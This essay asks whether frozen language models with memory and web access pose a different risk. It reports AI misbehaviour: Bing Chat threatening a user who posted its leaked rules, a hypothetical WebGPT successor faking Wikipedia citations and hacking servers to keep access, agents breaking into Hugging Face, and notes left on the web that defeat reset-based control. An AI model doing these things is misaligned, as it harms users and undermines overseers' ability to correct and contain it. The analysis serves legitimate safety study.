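# Frozen language models with memory and internet access: are they a different class of risk?

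## What a frozen model is, and what memory and internet access add

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Its weights, often many billions of numbers, determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets the weights, developers normally don't change them afterwards, and everyone who uses a given version uses the same weights. A model whose weights stay the same while people use it is called a frozen model. A company may later train a new version on records of past conversations, but the version in use keeps nothing from a conversation after it ends.

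Some people take this as a reason to regard such a model as fairly safe, because a program that keeps nothing and can only hand text back to a person has few ways of doing damage by itself. They argue that the same frozen weights become a materially different risk once the model can store notes and act on the internet (the access argument). The usual reply, the capability objection, is that risk depends mainly on how capable a model is and how well aligned (how reliably it does what its developers and users intend), and that access adds little. Much of the disagreement depends on details of how these systems work.

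### Weights, context and runs

A language model takes text as input, called its context, and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. The surrounding software picks one piece and adds it to the context, and the model repeats the computation. A run is the continuous work of one copy of a model, from its first input until it stops.

Within a run, a model can refer back to something from an hour earlier because that text is still in the context. Chat software typically keeps it there by sending the whole conversation to the model again with each new message. When the run ends, the context is lost unless a person or program has saved it. Suppose a user corrects a model's arithmetic on Monday and asks the same question in a new conversation on Tuesday. The model is just as likely to make the same mistake, because the correction never changed its weights.

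According to Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, a larger context window improves recall within a session, but nothing in it carries over to the next session automatically.

The formal version is short. Write θ for the weights, x for the context and y for the output. A bare model draws its output from a probability distribution

p_θ(y | x),

which reads "the probability of y, given x, under weights θ". Two outputs for the same x may differ, because the software draws at random, but the distribution itself stays put for as long as θ does. A developer who has tested the model on some set of inputs has therefore learned something lasting about those inputs.

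Now add a store of text, M, and let M_t stand for its contents at step t. The model draws an action a (a reply, a search, a command) from

p_θ(a | x, M_t).

The action has a result r, perhaps a web page or an error message, and the software writes what happened back into the store:

M_{t+1} = Write(M_t, x, a, r).

The weights carry no subscript t, because they never change. The store does, and the same request x can bring a different action at step 500 than at step 1. (The same formalism underlies the Memento-Team's *Memento-Skills* (2026), a system in which a frozen model improves from its own stored notes.)

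Both sides can find support in these formulas. In practice the software picks a few relevant passages from M_t and places them in the context, so the store only adds input. A person could in principle get the model to do anything a stored note leads it to do by typing the same note. The weights also limit what the model can do with that input, so instructions for breaking into a server are of no use to a model too weak to carry them out. The capability objection rests on these two points. The access argument starts from who writes the input. The developer and the user write the input to a bare model. With a store, part of the input comes from the model's own earlier outputs and part from strangers whose pages it fetched, and quite possibly no person has read any of it.

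### Where text can outlast a run

External memory is any place outside the weights where text stays after a run and a later run can read it. What matters is whether a later run can get at the text, whatever the place was built for. There are at least five such places:

- Saved notes. An agent (a model inside a program that lets it take actions with tools, see the results and continue) writes a file at the end of one run and opens it at the start of the next.
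- A searchable archive. Software keeps old transcripts or documents and retrieves passages by keyword or by similarity of meaning.
- A product's memory feature. The product extracts facts about the user from past conversations and slips them into later contexts, often without anyone asking for it on the day.
- A shared store. Several agents can read it and write to it. A common folder or a message board will do, whether or not anyone meant it for this purpose.
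- A public web page. An agent that can post a comment can leave text there for a later run, or for some other agent altogether.

Information can change when it is stored in long-term memory. Lin and colleagues describe four ways in which text enters this memory: a user's explicit instruction, automatic summaries of dialogue, observations of the environment, and sharing between agents. The software may later compress, merge or drop entries. A summary can make a user's tentative remark look like an established fact, even without an attacker. Some memory is also not stored as readable text. Lin and colleagues mention one system that keeps its memory in a matrix of numbers, which is updated as the system runs while the learned parameters remain fixed. A false entry there can't be corrected by opening a file and deleting a line.

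Read access to the internet lets a model fetch pages. Write access lets it change something at the other end, for example by posting, sending an email, filling in a form, buying something or running a command on somebody's server. The distinction is not entirely strict, since every request for a page also sends text to the machine that hosts it, and an agent can put private data into the address it requests. But the two carry different dangers. Read access brings strangers' text into the context, and some of it may work as a prompt injection, which is text in a page, file or message that the model treats as an instruction although its user never gave it. Write access lets the model's output have effects before any person has looked at it.

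Memory and internet access also affect each other. If an agent reads a hostile page and stores a summary, the hostile text can come back weeks later in an unrelated task, even after the page has gone. This is an example of memory poisoning, in which false or hostile text gets into an agent's external memory and affects later runs. Internet access can also act as memory. An agent that can both read and write to part of the web has external memory, even if its developer never built a memory feature or has switched it off.

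### A worked example with a password

The following numbers are invented. A thousand agents, all copies of one frozen model, work separately on a company's network. Each has an independent 0.1% chance of coming across an administrator's password during its run.

If the agents cannot pass anything on, the expected number that hold the password is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. The chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

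If the agents share a store, the chance that at least one of them finds the password is still 63%, because the store doesn't help any of them search. But once one agent has written the password down, all thousand can read it, so the expected number of holders rises from 1 to about 632. A single agent with a private notebook gets a similar benefit over time. In 1,000 successive runs, the expected number that hold the password is 1 without notes and about 368 with them, because every run after the first to find it also has it.

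The shared store adds nothing if one holder is enough to do all the damage, but it adds a great deal if the damage grows with the number of holders. It also makes a large difference when a job needs several pieces of information. Suppose a job takes two passwords, and each agent has the same 0.1% chance of finding each one, independently. The chance that at least one isolated agent finds both is about 0.1%. With a shared store, the chance of having both rises to about 40%, because different agents can find them.

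This result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the agents succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful for copies of one model because they have the same weights and will tend to look in the same places. In the extreme case, where either all of them find the password or none does, the store is useless. The second is the 0.1% success rate, which represents the model's capability. If the model were a thousand times worse at finding passwords, the chance that any agent has something to share would drop from 63% to about 0.1%. If it were ten times better but had no store, the expected number of agents with the password would rise only to 10. In this example, sharing matters more than a tenfold gain in skill, but only because the agents had some skill to begin with.

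### Three things "a different class of risk" can mean

People who argue over whether memory and internet access create a materially different class of risk often have different claims in mind, and evidence for one claim may have little bearing on the others.

The most ambitious claim is that agents create new kinds of harm. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) compares standalone language models with agents on six dimensions. In its account, the standalone model has no memory, doesn't learn while in use, controls no resources and affects the world only through text, whereas the agent can change its environment directly. The survey concludes that agents bring "qualitatively novel security risks", and names memory poisoning, tool misuse, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in whatever measures success) and emergent misalignment.

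Only some of the items on that list require memory or internet access. Memory poisoning is new more or less by definition, because it requires a memory to poison. Reward hacking, however, can arise in training, with no lasting store and no internet connection. "Only through text" is also a weaker limit than it looks, because a person can read the text and carry it out. Much of what is new seems to be that familiar harms such as theft or sabotage no longer need a person to carry them out. Lin and colleagues also write of a "qualitatively different threat landscape", and they give more specific reasons: a poisoned entry persists across sessions, the thing to be secured is a changing state rather than a single input, and contamination can spread between agents. But both papers are surveys of other people's findings, and a survey of attacks on agents cannot show how much worse off people are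 than they would be with the same model and no memory.

A more modest claim is that familiar harms become much more frequent or much more severe. The password example fits this claim, because stolen credentials are an old problem and only the number of holders changed. Supporting the claim requires rates of harm, ideally for the same weights with and without access, and a judgment about how large an increase is material. There is no natural cut-off, since a doubling of some grave harm may deserve more attention than a hundredfold increase in a nuisance.

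A narrower claim is that tests and safeguards made for the bare model no longer hold. In the notation above, a developer tested p_θ(a | x, M_0), with the store empty, and the public uses p_θ(a | x, M_500). The tests were sound, but they covered a different distribution. Safeguards can fail for the same reason. Lin and colleagues point out that a filter that inspects one exchange at a time may pass both the session in which hostile text enters memory and the later session in which the agent acts on it, because it does not check the two sessions together. They also describe an agent whose behaviour drifts as slightly biased memories accumulate, before any single entry is bad enough to trigger a classifier.

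This is the easiest of the three claims to establish, and it doesn't require any increase in harm. The claim is that any grounds there were for calling the model safe may not apply once it has tools. Someone who holds the capability objection can accept this and simply rerun the tests with the tools switched on.

### What hangs on the choice: the EU's rules

The choice between these meanings has practical consequences under the EU's AI Act, which has its own risk categories based on a different principle. The European Commission's FAQ on the Act lists four for AI systems: unacceptable risk, high risk, transparency risk, and minimal or no risk. Whether a system is high risk, for example, depends on its area of use, such as border control or law enforcement. Adding memory to a chatbot does not by itself change its category.

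The Act has a separate tier for the underlying models, the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", which brings extra duties. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that a model can enter this tier if its training compute exceeds a threshold, which the Act sets at 10^25 floating-point operations, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those the threshold captures. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Annex XIII Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists what the Commission must consider. The first criteria are the number of parameters, the data set and the training compute, none of which changes when a developer connects a frozen model to the internet. But *Recital 111*, as the European Commission publishes it, also includes a model's "level of autonomy and scalability, or the tools it has access to". The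 European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* traces this to point (e) of the annex and states that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" for designation. The same page describes the Commission's thinking on agents as preliminary and places agents under the existing rules for models and systems, with no category of their own.

On a plain reading, a model below the compute threshold could enter the tier partly because of what its developer had connected to it, even if its weights had not changed. The word "impact" leaves room for that. Someone who holds the capability objection can reply that Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. This disagreement may remain unresolved for some time. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), relying on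 a press report of an internal note, lists the systemic-risk criteria among the items the Commission de-prioritised for the year.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, goes into more detail. Signing it is voluntary, and its safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies whose models are in the systemic-risk tier. But the duties underlying that chapter are binding. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

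The code lists possible sources of systemic risk under separate headings, including capabilities and affordances. Capabilities include operating autonomously and using tools. Affordances include "access to tools", the level of human oversight, and interactions with other AI systems. The code therefore treats a model's ability to use a browser and its access to one as separate sources of risk. None of these lists mentions lasting memory by name, though they are explicitly open-ended. The closest entry is probably the capability "to adaptively learn new tasks".

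All three meanings of "a different class of risk" have a counterpart in the code. Take a company that has already assessed a model and now wants to release the same weights with a browser attached. The code's glossary treats versions with access to different tools as different versions of one model, and in comparisons it looks at each version singly. The company may hope to have the new version count as "similarly safe or safer", which would spare it the independent external evaluations. For that it must meet three conditions:

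- It does not reasonably foresee a "materially different systemic risk scenario", which is close to asking about new kinds of harm.
- The new version scores no higher on light-weight benchmarks, apart from negligible or immaterial differences. A browser might well leave those scores unchanged.
- It knows of no difference, in affordances among other things, from which one could reasonably foresee a material increase in the risk. Here the concern is with familiar harms that become more frequent or severe.

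The European Commission's code addresses the worry about outdated tests in its rules on evaluation. Signatories must test a model under conditions that match its expected use, including equivalent tool access. They must also update their report to the EU's AI Office when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for the model's safety has been "materially undermined", and the code lists "access to additional tools" as one possible cause. If the cause is a deliberate change to a model already on the market, the company must finish the new report and the full risk assessment behind it before releasing the change. A company that adds browsing to unchanged weights therefore has to decide beforehand whether the addition is material, a word that the code's glossary does not define.

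## WebGPT and Bing Chat: the argument and the objections to it

OpenAI faced a version of this decision in 2021, before the EU's rules existed. Its researchers wanted to connect GPT-3, a 2020 language model, to the live web and had to judge how dangerous that would be. Their answer led to a dispute that already contained most of the reasoning for and against the access argument.

### What WebGPT could do on the web

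*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, OpenAI, December 2021) describes a version of GPT-3 that answers questions using a text-only browser. The researchers first collected about 6,000 records of people researching questions in the same browser. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a section of Reddit where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers trained GPT-3 further on these records to teach it to use the browser. They also had people compare about 21,500 pairs of the model's answers, and trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer.

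The model browsed in a loop. The software showed it a written summary with the question, the text of the page in view, the passages quoted so far, its past actions and the number of actions left. The model replied with a single command, which could be to search with Bing, click a link, find text on a page, scroll, go back, quote a passage or stop. The software ignored anything else it wrote. After each command, the software gave the model a new summary in a fresh context. When the browsing ended, the model wrote an answer from the passages it had quoted.

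Because every step began with a fresh context, the summary was the model's only memory of what it had done. The summary lasted for only one question, so WebGPT had no external memory in the sense used here. But OpenAI gave it live web access during training as well as in use, so browsing also changed its weights.

People preferred the best WebGPT version's answers to those of the human researchers 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to catch popular misconceptions, WebGPT gave more answers that were both true and informative as it got larger, but plain GPT-3 did not. This might suggest that a browser helps a more capable model more, though WebGPT also had extra training, and its larger versions chose their final answer from more attempts. The web also introduced errors. Asked whether you will succeed if you dream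 of doing something and make a wish, GPT-3 replied that it had no comment, whereas WebGPT replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

WebGPT had read access to the web and nominally no write access. It could not fill in a form, post a message or send an email. However, OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement of the system that searching and following links can themselves have side effects. A browser follows a link by sending the server a GET request, which under web standards should not change anything significant. Many sites break this rule, and on those a link can log a user out, delete a file or ban somebody. Most such links work only for someone with an account on the site, which limits what a browser without accounts could do.

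Nakano and colleagues gave an example of the risk of wider access. People scored the answers partly by whether trustworthy references supported them, so a model that could fill in forms could edit a Wikipedia article and cite its own edit to get a better score. It would not learn this from human demonstrators who never did it. But reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour preceded a high score, would probably reinforce the trick if the model ever happened to try it.

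This example needs write access, and the edited page would also serve as external memory for the model. But the incentive existed without write access. The researchers warned that their scoring already rewarded a model for choosing references that people would find convincing, whether or not these reflected the evidence fairly, and they saw early signs of this problem. Proponents of the capability objection would say that training created the incentive and that a web form would only have allowed a worse version of the same behaviour.

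Jacob Hilton, one of the project's four leaders, later extended the example in an interview for *AI Safety Concepts Writeup*, by the science writer Chris Patrick and a co-author. He imagined a far more capable successor that edits Wikipedia to support a wrong answer. When people take away its access, the model regains it by breaking into Wikipedia's servers and continues editing.

Nakano and colleagues considered the risk from WebGPT itself very low because the browser had no command for editing anything and the model seemed far too weak to obtain more access than its developers had given it. They did not say how much each reason mattered. They added that the burden of proof for giving a model web access should rise with its capabilities, even during training, and suggested tripwire tests to give early warning if a model began to exploit its environment.

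### Habryka: memory and training

In 2022 WebGPT was the subject of an argument on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, thought the project was a step in a bad direction. Hilton defended it, as did Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had founded the Alignment Research Center. Both defenders had ties to the project. Nakano and colleagues thank Christiano and another researcher, Beth Barnes, for suggesting it.

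Habryka did not think that GPT-3 with a browser was dangerous. He worried about later models, and in particular about plans for getting useful work out of advanced models that nobody fully trusts. He recalled hearing one such plan from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would have the models report on each other, give them few resources, reset them regularly and allow them no lasting memory. Spelled out, and with the opening premise supplied, Habryka's argument is this:

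1. A model that keeps nothing between runs will struggle to carry out a plan that takes many runs.
2. Many proposals for using advanced models safely rely on that limit.
3. A model with direct access to the internet can leave text there and find it again.
4. Those proposals therefore lose much of their protection once the model has such access, even if its developer never gave it a memory.

The claim that a model can leave text on the internet and find it again does not apply to WebGPT, which had no write access and could not read whatever traces its searches left in Microsoft's logs. For a model that can post, finding the text again is the harder part, because a later run starts without knowing that the text exists. It would have to find the text by luck or work out where an earlier copy would have put it. Copies of one model tend to look in the same places, which makes this easier. But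 the model would also need a reason to leave notes for itself, and the argument includes none.

The opening premise is also open to doubt, because a lack of memory might not prevent serious harm. A sufficiently capable model might do serious damage within one run. It might also arrive at the same plan in every run without notes, because the same weights can produce the plan again.

Other participants doubted that anyone really relied on such proposals. One of them could not name a single person at OpenAI or Anthropic who was interested in extensive "boxing", the field's word for confining a model so that it has little contact with the outside world. Habryka answered with a passage from OpenAI's own writing, according to which models that help with alignment research would not need unrestricted internet access. Christiano took a different line. He thought that models doing this sort of work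 would have much better means of causing trouble than the web, such as access to a company's internal systems and a part in improving its AI. This makes the internet look less important, but it doesn't rescue a plan that depends on resets. If the plan counts on a reset to wipe out what a model has accumulated, a note on a public web page defeats it. (Seth Herd, another writer on alignment, has since extended the worry about memory to changes in a system's behaviour as it learns.)

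Habryka also objected to WebGPT's training, which he described as roughly "reinforcement learning on the internet". He argued that such training strongly rewards agency, meaning the pursuit of goals through long chains of actions, in a setting where many actions have permanent effects and people cannot supervise everything. A model that gains approval in this setting may become more strategic. It may also become deceptively aligned, meaning that it behaves well only because people are judging it.

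The description fits WebGPT only partly. Nakano and colleagues trained some versions with reinforcement learning, but not the three in their main evaluations. Those three had learned by imitating people, and the largest wrote 64 answers to each question, from which the reward model picked the best. People preferred answers chosen this way, known as rejection sampling, to those from imitation alone 68% of the time, while they preferred answers from reinforcement learning to those from imitation alone 58% of the time. Christiano added that the training rewarded the model based on people's judgments of its answers and browsing, and took no account of long-term consequences on the web.

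The objection is harder to dismiss if it is read as a forecast of where the field was going, because a later developer could use the same browser with more reinforcement learning, more commands and looser supervision. It also applies indirectly to frozen models. If training on the web makes a model more inclined to seek approval by dubious means, the model keeps that inclination when its weights are frozen, even without a browser.

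Habryka expected WebGPT to draw other developers in the same direction. Another participant pointed out that Facebook's AI researchers had published a language model with search-engine access six months earlier. But that model could not click links or decide what to do next on a page. The software only added search results to the conversation.

Christiano said he would see things very differently if WebGPT accounted for more than 0.1% of the risk from OpenAI's activities. Habryka thought 1% was a more reasonable starting point, because the project took up 4–5% of the company's research staff. Christiano replied that the direct risk came overwhelmingly from training smarter models and from releasing AI to the public. These were guesses, partly about different things, because Christiano was counting direct harm and Habryka included the encouragement WebGPT gave to others.

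### Christiano and Hilton: would a dangerous model need the web?

Christiano's main argument is that a model smart enough to cause a catastrophe with internet access could very likely cause one without it. A developer who relies on keeping such a model offline is therefore in an unstable position, because a single leak could be disastrous. Worse, a custom of keeping models offline might lead people to build much stronger models before regarding them as dangerous.

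Christiano reasoned that intelligence and access both make a model more useful, so a developer who gives up access has to make the model smarter to compensate. He thought most of the catastrophic risk comes from making models smarter, so he preferred a weaker model with more access to a stronger model with less.

The rule can be written down. Let c stand for capability and a for access, and let u(c, a) be how useful the system is and r(c, a) how risky. Both rise with c and with a. If a developer wants a fixed amount of usefulness, trading some capability for more access lowers the risk when

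(∂r/∂c) / (∂u/∂c) > (∂r/∂a) / (∂u/∂a).

Christiano's argument requires that a small gain in usefulness add more risk when it comes from capability than when it comes from access. This can be true even if access is quite dangerous. Showing that a browser makes a model more harmful is therefore not enough to refute the argument. An experiment would also have to show that a smarter model without the browser could do the same job with less risk.

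The formula also shows two assumptions behind the rule. The first is that usefulness is fixed, but a developer under commercial pressure may well want both the strongest model and the widest access, and so would not trade one for the other. The second is that capability is a single quantity. One participant objected to this, suggesting that people might want systems that are brilliant at one task and ignorant of much else in the world. On that view, restricting access is partly a way of controlling what a model knows.

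The inference that a model dangerous with web access would be dangerous without it is also much weaker for ordinary harms, such as sending abusive emails or buying goods with a stolen card. A chatbot without tools needs a person to carry these out, however clever it is. This doesn't refute Christiano, who was writing about catastrophes, but his argument hardly applies to most of the harm an agent might do day to day.

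Earlier that year, in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, Hilton (2022) had made a related argument about catching problems early. (LMs are language models, and AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) He wrote that more capable models need less access to the outside world to do harm, so only severe restrictions would make a meaningful difference to safety, and these would hamper research in ways he found hard to justify. He preferred to assess each project's risks beforehand and then monitor the project. Research like WebGPT could then reveal problems while the stakes were low.

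Habryka drew the opposite conclusion from the same premise. If even slight access will one day be enough to cause great harm, he thought, developers ought to restrict access heavily and accept the drawbacks. He also disputed that only severe restrictions help, since milder ones might still make it harder for a model to build up a good picture of the world or to learn how to manipulate people. He did not object to looking for risky behaviour early, provided that the researchers used strong safeguards and made clear that such work should soon stop. He thought the WebGPT team had not made this clear.

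Hilton's premise implies that any particular model needs some minimum of access to do a given harm, and keeping the model below that minimum is worth a great deal. The minimum shrinks only from one generation of models to the next. The premise therefore doesn't settle the matter, which depends on how long the period lasts in which a model can do serious damage with access but cannot get out of a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running software. If it lasts for years, restrictions on access are valuable for years. Hilton mentioned this period but was not persuaded that WebGPT set a precedent that would make it more dangerous. Habryka thought that much alignment research was meant to work in just that period. Neither estimated its length.

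Hilton thought developers should consider carefully before training models on tasks that "actually require real-world side effects". Booking a flight requires them, while looking up a fact does not. This is close to the distinction between read access and write access, but a model whose task only requires reading may still have tools that can write. If it edits a page to make its answer look better, as in the Wikipedia example, it causes a side effect that the task never called for. Limiting the tasks alone would not prevent this, so the developer would have to limit the tools as well.

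### Bing Chat finds a report about itself

In early February 2023 Microsoft released a new version of its Bing search engine to selected users, with a chatbot that could search the web during a conversation. Hidden instructions at the start of each conversation gave the chatbot the internal name Sydney and told it not to disclose that name. A user, Kevin Liu, got it to reveal these instructions, and Willison (2023) published extracts on his blog on 9 February. One rule was that Sydney should refuse to disclose or change its rules because they were "confidential and permanent".

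Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student from Germany, then got what appeared to be the same list, according to Time's *Bing's AI Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter* (2023). According to *Sydney Bing Wikipedia Article Sydney Microsoft Prometheus*, an encyclopedia-style account on LessWrong, he posted the rules on Twitter on 9 February, and when he asked the chatbot five days later what it thought of him, it searched the web and found his tweet. As he reported in *Sydney aka Bing found out I tweeted her rules and is pissed*, the chatbot called him a "potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality" and wrote, "My rules are more important than not harming you".

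At least one other person, Ben Thompson of the technology newsletter Stratechery, got a comparable result. He had tried to reproduce several of the strange conversations that users were reporting, but the same prompts never seemed to work for him. He succeeded when he asked about von Hagen. This makes sense if the tweet was part of the cause, because any conversation could retrieve it, while a reply that depended on earlier turns in someone else's chat would be much harder to reproduce. But Thompson also wondered whether Bing was learning or Microsoft was updating it, and two people's conversations cannot rule out either explanation.

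The tweet served partly as a memory. Text that the chatbot had produced in one conversation reached the public web and stayed on Twitter after that conversation ended. A search then brought a report of it into a later conversation.

But this was a limited kind of memory, different from what Habryka had in mind. Von Hagen wrote the tweet, and the chatbot had no control over what he included. The later conversation also did not depend on the earlier one having happened, since a search would have found the tweet in the same way if von Hagen had invented the rules as a hoax. It would therefore be misleading to say that the chatbot remembered him, when it had only read about him. Its account was also not very accurate. According to BGR's *ChatGPT in Microsoft Bing threatens user as AI seems to be losing*, the chatbot dated his document to 2022 instead of 2023 and wrote that the weakness had been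 fixed, which BGR doubted.

A chatbot with only read access cannot decide to leave itself a message, so Habryka's scenario still requires write access. But even if a company withholds write access and memory features, strangers can still give the chatbot information about its past, some of it false, by getting pages into the search results.

Search explains how the chatbot found von Hagen's tweet, but not why it was hostile. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, collected alarming conversations from several users in *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*. He was surprised by how poorly trained the chatbot seemed, and he thought many of its failures were either new or worse than those of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had launched the previous November. He also raised the more worrying possibility that Bing Chat used a larger model and that such failures are harder to train out of larger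 models.

The writer Gwern Branwen, in a comment under *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, put more weight on training. He guessed that Microsoft was using an early GPT-4 that had not gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers use people's ratings to steer a model towards acceptable replies. He thought Microsoft had been in a hurry and had trained the model on sample dialogues instead. He said web searches were another cause, because they put unpredictable new text into the model's context. He later added that others had confirmed his guess about the model.

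Bing Chat differed from ChatGPT in at least three ways that could explain its behavior: weak training, a more capable model and live search. WebGPT offers a rough comparison, since it had search and training on human preferences, and its developers reported no threats. That fits Gwern's emphasis on training, but WebGPT was built on a weaker model and answered single questions, so there were fewer occasions for conflict with users. A commenter under von Hagen's post thought the chatbot was imitating science fiction. That may well explain the tone of its replies, but it has little bearing on the role of memory, because a retrieved tweet can also prompt such imitation.

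Much of the wider record is anecdotal. Hubinger worked from screenshots and could not be certain they were all genuine. People tended to post the most striking conversations, so the collection does not show how often such replies occurred. Microsoft told journalists that Sydney was the internal code name of an earlier version of the chat feature, but this is not evidence about memory. Nobody outside the company could run the same model with search switched off. Only a small part of the case is well supported, namely that a chatbot found a recent report about its own rules and produced threatening text about the person who had posted it, though it had no means of acting on the threat.

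### Four claims and a rival prediction

The dispute over WebGPT ran mostly on intuition, and Bing Chat added a single case with several possible causes. The access argument can be broken down into claims that experiments and incidents can bear out or count against:

1. **A frozen model can gain ability from stored text.** The same weights should do better at new tasks with a full store than with an empty one, and the gain should disappear when somebody deletes the store. If a well-written prompt gives the same gain from the start, the store mainly saves a person the trouble of writing it.
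2. **Resetting the model does not remove what it stored.** The test is whether later runs find the text and act on it, particularly when nobody has told them to look.
3. **Safe behaviour in chat does not carry over to tool use.** A model that refuses a harmful request in conversation may carry it out when it has a browser. Testing this requires the same weights and the same requests in both settings. WebGPT cannot serve as a test, because OpenAI changed the weights when it added the browser.
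4. **The model's actions reach people who never agreed to the test.** Von Hagen was deliberately probing a product that he had chosen to use. The readers of a falsified Wikipedia article would have made no such choice, and neither had the company Hugging Face when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026.

If the capability objection is right, a strong model should be able to do more damage than a weak one with the same tools. Alignment complicates the test, because a newer model may be both more capable and better behaved, and so could cause harm less often. A fair comparison would need models that differ in ability but have had similar safety training, and those are hard to find.

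Even a clear result would not fully answer the question. The table below gives invented numbers of harmful outcomes per 1,000 tasks under three explanations for the harm.

| Account | Weak model, no access | Weak model, access | Strong model, no access | Strong model, access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability matters most | 1 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Access matters most | 1 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Harm requires both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

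With access held fixed, harm rises with capability on all of these accounts, from 2 to 20, from 10 to 20 and from 0 to 20. The rival prediction can therefore come true without counting against the access argument. To count against it, the prediction must be that a change in capability affects the rate of harm much more than a change in access does. The final column is also the same for every account, and it is usually the only one that can be filled in from an incident report, which describes a capable model that already had its tools. To tell the accounts apart, someone has to run the same weights without the tools or give the same tools to a weaker model.

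## Voyager and Memento-Skills: how a frozen model improves from stored notes

The claim about ability is the easiest of these to test, and researchers have been testing it since 2023, mostly to build more useful agents. Nearly all of the tasks are harmless, such as playing a game or fixing bugs, so the results measure what a store adds to a model's abilities but give no direct evidence about harm.

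### Voyager: a library of programs

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, had GPT-4 play Minecraft, a video game in which players explore a landscape, gather materials and make tools from them. The researchers could only send GPT-4 text and read its replies, so anything the system learned had to stay outside the weights. They stored it as programs. The system works in a cycle:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the player's position, health, belongings and surroundings, along with a list of the tasks completed and failed so far, and proposes the next task.
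2. The software searches the library for the five most relevant programs and puts them in the context.
3. GPT-4 writes a program for the task, which can call the older programs.
4. The software runs the program in the game and returns any errors, for example that the player needs two more planks. GPT-4 then revises the program.
5. A separate call to GPT-4 checks whether the task is complete and suggests corrections if it isn't. After four failed rounds, the system moves on to another task.
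6. If the program worked, the software saves it in the library under a short description.

Over 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as earlier agents. It made its first wooden tool after an average of 6 rounds. AutoGPT, an agent program that the researchers had adapted to Minecraft, took 92 rounds with GPT-4. Two other agents, ReAct and Reflexion, never made one.

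The library explains very little of that early lead, because Voyager needed only 7 rounds without it. The library helped more with harder tools. Voyager reached iron tools after 21 rounds with the library and 29 without, and it made a diamond tool in one of three runs with the library and in none of three without. Three runs are too few to show much, but Wang and colleagues found that progress levelled off in later stages when they removed the library.

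The best test of stored knowledge in the Voyager paper put the player in a new world with no belongings and set four new tasks, three times each. Voyager completed all 12 attempts with its library of stored programs and 11 without it. On the three tasks that both versions always completed, the library cut the number of rounds by 22% to 40%. AutoGPT failed all 12 attempts on its own but completed four when given the same library. So the library mostly saved Voyager effort, but it let AutoGPT do things it had not managed before, with no change to the underlying GPT-4.

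However, the contents of the library depended on the model's ability, because a model that can't write a working program has nothing useful to save. Voyager found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the programs as when GPT-3.5 did.

### Memento-Skills: rewriting the notes after a mistake

Voyager saved only programs that worked. *Memento-Skills*, from March 2026, also changes its stored skills after a failure. Each skill is a folder of written instructions, prompts and code. The system uses Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash as its frozen model and starts with five basic skills, such as searching the web and using a command line.

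For each question, a small separate model called the router picks a skill, and Gemini follows it to produce an answer. A judge then compares this with the correct answer. If the answer is wrong, a language model reads the record of the attempt, picks out the skill most responsible and rewrites its files. It also writes a short general tip for later questions. If a skill keeps failing, the system replaces it with a different approach. Before keeping a rewritten skill, the software runs it on an invented test case and undoes the change if it fails. (The router did need training. The team trained it beforehand on artificial examples, so only the main model is frozen.)

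Memento-Skills evaluates its system on two sets of questions. GAIA contains practical questions that require web browsing and other tools. The system learned from 100 of them and was then tested on 65 others. Humanity's Last Exam contains very hard academic questions written by experts, with 788 used for learning and 342 for the test. The full system scored 66.0% on GAIA, compared with 52.3% for a version that could not rewrite its skills or add new ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, the full system scored 38.7% and the restricted version scored 17.9%.

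These gains show what rewriting skills adds to a system that already has some, because the weaker version still retrieved skills and collected feedback. Memento-Skills does not compare either version with Gemini alone, so it does not measure the gain over the same model without memory.

It is also unclear how much of the GAIA gain came from stored experience. The team found that most of the skills improved during learning were never used in the test, because no test question was similar enough. The full system had also scored 65.1% on its first attempts at the learning questions, almost the same as its final test score. One possible explanation is that the system can write a new skill on the spot when nothing in its library fits, which would help even with an empty library. (Its score on the learning questions later rose to 91.6%, but only by retrying the same questions after the judge had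 marked them.)

The evidence for transfer is better on Humanity's Last Exam, where the questions fall into eight subjects. The system often reused a skill it had improved on one biology question to answer other biology questions in the test. This suggests that stored skills help most when later work resembles earlier work, as it does in many ordinary jobs.

### Learning without an answer key

An agent at work usually has nobody to tell it the correct answer. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, therefore had the model judge its own attempts. After each task, it wrote short notes on what had worked or gone wrong, and the software added them to a store that began empty. For each later task, the software put the most relevant notes in the context. On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic copies of websites, the same weights did better with these notes in all three cases:

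| Model | Without memory | With ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 46.3% |

The form of the notes mattered. Storing full records of past attempts raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by only 1.6 points, and storing successful routines lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 0.9 points.

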